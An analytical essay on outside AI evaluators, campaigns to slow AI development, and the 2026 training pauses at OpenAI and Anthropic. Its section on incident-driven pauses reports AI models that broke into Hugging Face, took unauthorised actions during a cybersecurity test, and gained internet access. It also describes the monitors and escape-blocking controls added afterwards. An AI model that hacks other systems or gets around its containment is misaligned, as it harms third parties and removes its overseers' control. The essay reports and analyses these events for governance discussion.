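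OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible evaluators. He thought the pilot plausibly met the White House accord but fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI described the pilot as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge, so he suspected the company was retreating to the weaker promise.

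### The need for permission

Evaluators need a company's permission to enter, and a company that dislikes their findings might not invite them back. In the early 2026 pilot, any of the four companies could withdraw partway through. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, though it stood by its conclusions. One commenter read a footnote in the report as an admission that METR had avoided unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships.

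Personal ties could have a similar effect. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from examining Anthropic. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is awkward because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire refused, which counts in its favour, but Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work.

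METR's record with Anthropic is some evidence that METR does not withhold criticism out of fear. In May, METR (2026) published a finding that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access in August and desks in October. But Anthropic wants a reputation for openness more than most developers do, so other companies might react differently.

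Publication rights make evaluators less dependent on the company's goodwill. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects what readers can judge. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These rights don't give the public the missing evidence, but they prevent a company from presenting a heavily restricted review as one that found no problems.

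A legal mandate, such as Illinois's audit requirement or the one proposed in the FRONTIER Act, would go further by preventing a developer from keeping all evaluators out, though a developer that chose its own evaluator could still replace a strict one with a lenient one. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors represent a government that can compel a bank to cooperate, while METR works at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

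### Whether an evaluator has stopped a model

No outside evaluator is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a frontier model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their releases, but it has no power to hold a model back. Even under Amodei's September pledge, embedded evaluators' only jobs are to check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models.

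METR published a summary of its GPT-5.6 tests on June 26, the day OpenAI confirmed that it would limit the model's release. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, so the timing doesn't show that METR influenced the decision.

The closest thing to a counterexample is the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 two weeks earlier, which resulted from a finding by outside researchers. But those researchers worked for Amazon, not an independent evaluator, and their finding led to the withdrawal because officials could act on it through export controls. METR had no comparable ally when it concluded that Anthropic could not confidently rule out misalignment.

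An evaluator might also influence a release through people who can halt it, such as the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, who need technical evidence for their decisions. The reasons for the two delays the committee requested aren't public, so an outside test may have contributed to one of them.

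## Calls to slow down and the delays of 2026

No outside evaluator is known to have stopped a frontier model, but OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training in 2026. By then, people had been asking developers to slow down for more than three years. Because these delays affected training itself, they are an important test of whether advocates can constrain a developer.

### Campaigns from outside

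In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They asked every developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused.

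No leading developer announced a pause. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Google released Gemini in December. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the letter asked, but for its own reasons. Musk registered xAI in the same month as the letter and announced the company in July. A pause by his rivals would have given him time to catch up.

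In October 2025 the institute organised a broader statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but none of the leading developers' chief executives did.

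Others protested in person. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi demanded that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers stopped too. Neither company announced any change in its plans.

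Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. The suit seeks to block further development of the most advanced models. It relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If the nonprofits won, all five companies would have to stop together, so none would fall behind the others, though Chinese developers could continue. The case is too new to have had much effect, but it is another example of a warning that creates trouble for the company that issued it.

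Nobody has shown that any of these campaigns changed a training run. They may have made it easier for the companies' employees to speak up. Unlike campaigners, employees can withhold something a developer needs, namely their work.

### What the staff asked for

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A week later, employees of several leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development.

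Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the letter in full. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that society may need to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

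The AI workers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it when the time came.

Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories the day after publication, and Willison (2026) noted that the total had reached 1,324 by August 2. Mowshowitz also quotes Andrew Trask's estimate, based on slightly earlier figures, that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed (546 of 5,567 people), compared with 3.3% at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind (199 of 10,219). These percentages are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn.

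These shares are small, but many senior people signed, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood on the first day, which also includes OpenAI's pretraining systems lead and others who build models. Of the 1,134 people on that list, 267 signed anonymously, perhaps because they worried about how their employers or colleagues would react.

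If they did, their employers' response should have reassured them, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Altman said OpenAI had even helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This makes it hard to describe the letter as pressure on management. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on bosses, as in 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. The 2026 signatories made no threats, and their bosses agreed with them and were lobbying the government alongside them.

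The letter could still restrain the companies later. Executives who have publicly asked for a way to slow down will find it more awkward to oppose one, and staff now know how many of their colleagues share their concerns.

### Soares's criticism

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the letter clause by clause and thought it was progress but "softpedaling". The letter opens with the claim that AI could make the future dramatically better, though this is not guaranteed. Soares replied that experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, officials would close it immediately, and nobody would be impressed by a statement that the bridge could lead to better commutes.

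Soares also objected to the signatories' reasons for buying time, which were to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Readers could take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes hack other companies, when many signatories meant the loss of human control. He thinks security measures and oversight would be useless against machines that are rapidly improving themselves, so mentioning them makes the problem seem more manageable than it is. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

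Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version of that clause but defended the letter, because it would have had many fewer signatures with the word "stop" in it. Whether leaving the word out was the right choice depends on what the signatures achieve. A vague request is useful if it leads to real preparations, since governments and companies can settle the details later. But a company sacrifices almost nothing by endorsing a vague request, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements are weak evidence of what they would give up.

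The request has led to some follow-up work. IFP, a Washington think tank, published recommendations based on the letter. One was that the United States use its talks with China to agree on guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and signed its accord with six companies. Neither the hotline nor the accord gives anyone a way to slow several developers at once.

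### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training that summer, and OpenAI paused again in September. All three pauses, unlike Anthropic's November delay, followed incidents in which models did something the company had not authorised.

| Delay in 2026 | What the company stopped | Incident behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced in August | Some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face break-in |
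| Anthropic, several weeks, disclosed around September 1 | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, at least six weeks from November | Pretraining of its next model | None, according to Amodei |

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the July letter. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who works at OpenAI, wrote, "Pacing the frontier success story?"

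The dates don't fit that explanation well. By July 30, two days after the letter appeared, Altman had said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. It is unclear whether he meant the pause the company announced in August. Anthropic paused after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, and after another incident reported at about the same time. The letter may have made the companies pause for longer or disclose more, but each had an obvious reason to pause without it.

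That reason was partly commercial. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. A company whose products attack other businesses can expect lawsuits, worried customers and new restrictions, so even one indifferent to safety would want to find the fault before continuing. The pauses delayed training, but they are weak evidence that safety advocates constrained either developer.

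OpenAI may also have had to pause under its own safety framework. Several outside experts told Fortune that the break-in might have crossed the framework's "critical" threshold, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development until it had better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the break-in did cross the threshold, the pause would be the clearest case so far of a developer stopping a training run because of a written promise.

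Both companies used the time to add safeguards. OpenAI installed monitors that alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system to block attempts to escape a test and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, before any of these incidents.

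OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent a research model from gaining limited internet access in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company then paused again and now runs frontier training without live internet access. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the summer pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Outsiders could not check how much training either company had stopped, or whether it would do the same after the next incident. Roon asked that next time the companies slow down before losing control of anything.

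### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had signed the July letter, resigned in early September. His announcement drew more than 115 million views. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

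Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which might benefit if Anthropic slowed down, but that is a weak reason to doubt him because his warning covered the whole industry. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, though he expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. His resignation is better evidence of real fear inside AI companies than of past bad behavior by Anthropic.

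On September 12, a few days after Coxon quit, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slower race to superintelligence. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the essay's main immediate commitment. The resignation may have affected the essay's timing or tone, but Anthropic had already written around September 1 that it would say more about pacing "in the coming weeks".

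Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would host embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The other two steps depended on governments, and antitrust law limited what developers could agree among themselves, so the essay did not slow Anthropic's own training.

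Musk and Altman both supported the call, according to *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026). Like the July endorsements, their support required little, since none of them had to slow down unless the others did.

### Anthropic slows down without an incident

Anthropic went further in November. According to Amodei's second essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Anthropic had decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for its next generation of models. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that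 he said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

The company is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, according to a comment under StanislavKrym's post that summarizes the essay. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will test a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier", during which it won't use that model for research that makes future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) explained in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

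Amodei wants the law to require a longer version of the 14-day wait. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which then build even better ones, eventually without any human understanding the process. He proposed that a significantly more capable model should not help develop its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an official agency could extend substantially.

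The wait Anthropic has adopted is thus less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei thinks the law should impose. This is consistent with his argument that a company loses less by waiting when its competitors must wait too. It also gives some idea of how much Anthropic is willing to do alone.

Amodei still thinks that pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. The commenter who summarised the essay defended this position by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible. The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but any developer can believe that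 it is the careful one. The argument also leaves out the possibility that competition from Anthropic makes the others go faster.

### How six weeks can become a few days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considered it less significant. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. The group's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

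The main reason is that Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. During the six weeks, its staff can keep looking for better training methods, continue reinforcement learning on existing models and run experiments on the chips that pretraining would have used. When the run begins in January, they can apply what they have learned since November.

Anthropic loses the new model's help with research for six weeks. If the model would have made that research 6% faster, Anthropic would lose about two and a half days of progress (6% of 42 days). If it would have made research 30% faster, the loss would be nearly 13 days. These figures are only illustrative and much simpler than Lifland's model, but they show why the loss depends heavily on how much each new model speeds up research. METR's finding that AI had caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is a reason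 to suspect that the true loss is above the bottom of that range.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect than the six-week delay because it would apply to every new frontier model. Anthropic's research would always depend on models at least two weeks old, which would matter more the faster models improved. If they improved by 1% a day, a two-week-old model would be about 13% worse than the newest one, and at 5% a day it would be only about half as good.

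| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures in this table are Lifland's medians, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A company that could release a series of minor updates without waiting would lose much less time. Anthropic describes its own 14-day wait as an experiment, so the company might end it before it produces the delays in the table.

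Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. More importantly, the model measures time rather than safety. Six weeks of security work could stop someone from stealing the next AI model's weights, which might matter far more than a few extra days of preparation. But a developer that makes no similar promise could reach dangerous capabilities first, and then Anthropic's restraint would gain the world even less time than the model estimates.

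Amodei's and Lifland's assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei compared the delay with the gap between competitors, while Lifland compared it with the time left until AI becomes dangerous. If Anthropic's next model goes on sale six weeks late, the company could lose a lot of revenue in 2027 without much effect on when dangerous AI arrives. But if Lifland is right that Anthropic's research loses only a few days, the delay would also do little harm to the company's long-term position, making it a smaller sacrifice than Amodei suggested.

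Lifland agrees with much of what Amodei wants from the law, including embedded evaluators and waiting periods, but they disagree about how hard the problem is. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so by his standard almost any voluntary delay is too short. Because that is far longer than America's lead over China, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

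### Whether the calls were timed for the share sale

Anthropic called for a slowdown while preparing the largest share sale on record, and its critics had long accused it of using safety to attract investors. Two days after Amodei's first essay, Randall (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. Critics suspect that Anthropic timed its warnings to convince investors that it had both the most powerful models and the most responsible managers.

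Some of Anthropic's statements came close to steps in its listing, but the company spent more than five months preparing the sale, so almost anything it said during that time would have. On June 4, within days of filing confidentially for the listing, it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Amodei's September essay appeared about ten weeks before the sale on November 19.

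The July letter is the hardest to explain in this way. More than half of the signatories worked for other companies and had no reason to help Anthropic sell shares. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which explains its timing much better. OpenAI had also been preparing to sell shares, and Altman supported the same calls to slow down. But he called a listing "ill-advised" in September, and OpenAI postponed its own until 2027. He might have been expected to hurry if warnings were a good way to sell shares, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait, such as its finances.

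Amodei announced the pretraining delay, Anthropic's most expensive commitment, eleven days after the share sale, too late to attract any investors to it. A more cynical explanation for the timing is that Anthropic held back bad news until investors had bought. Amodei wrote that the company had decided "recently" but gave no date, so the public can't tell whether executives made the decision before the sale.

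Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day the delay was announced. Other news may have caused the rise, and most employees could not yet sell their shares, so few could have profited from it immediately. Still, the delay would be stronger evidence of sincerity if it had worried investors.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic lost by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. If Anthropic was still short of chips, it could use the ones it had set aside for pretraining to serve paying customers. OpenAI had lost time to its own pauses, so waiting was less risky for Anthropic. Better protection for model weights also has commercial value, because the weights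 are extremely expensive to produce and could be stolen.

Even so, Anthropic probably would not have delayed for commercial reasons alone. It had no incident to investigate, its scaling policy did not appear to require a pause, and no regulator had publicly demanded one. It could have improved its security while the training run went ahead, as developers usually do. The delay therefore looks like a real constraint, though a small one if Lifland's estimate is roughly right. The credit belongs mainly to Anthropic's leaders, some of whom had signed the July letter along with hundreds of their employees. Outsiders can't tell how much those employees influenced the decision.

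METR's evaluators inside Anthropic could help establish what the company gave up, if it let them compare its original training schedule with how it used its chips from November to January. Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend the delay may also be more informative than its announcement in November. If OpenAI or Google releases a better model before then, Anthropic will lose more by waiting longer, and investors may be less relaxed about it.
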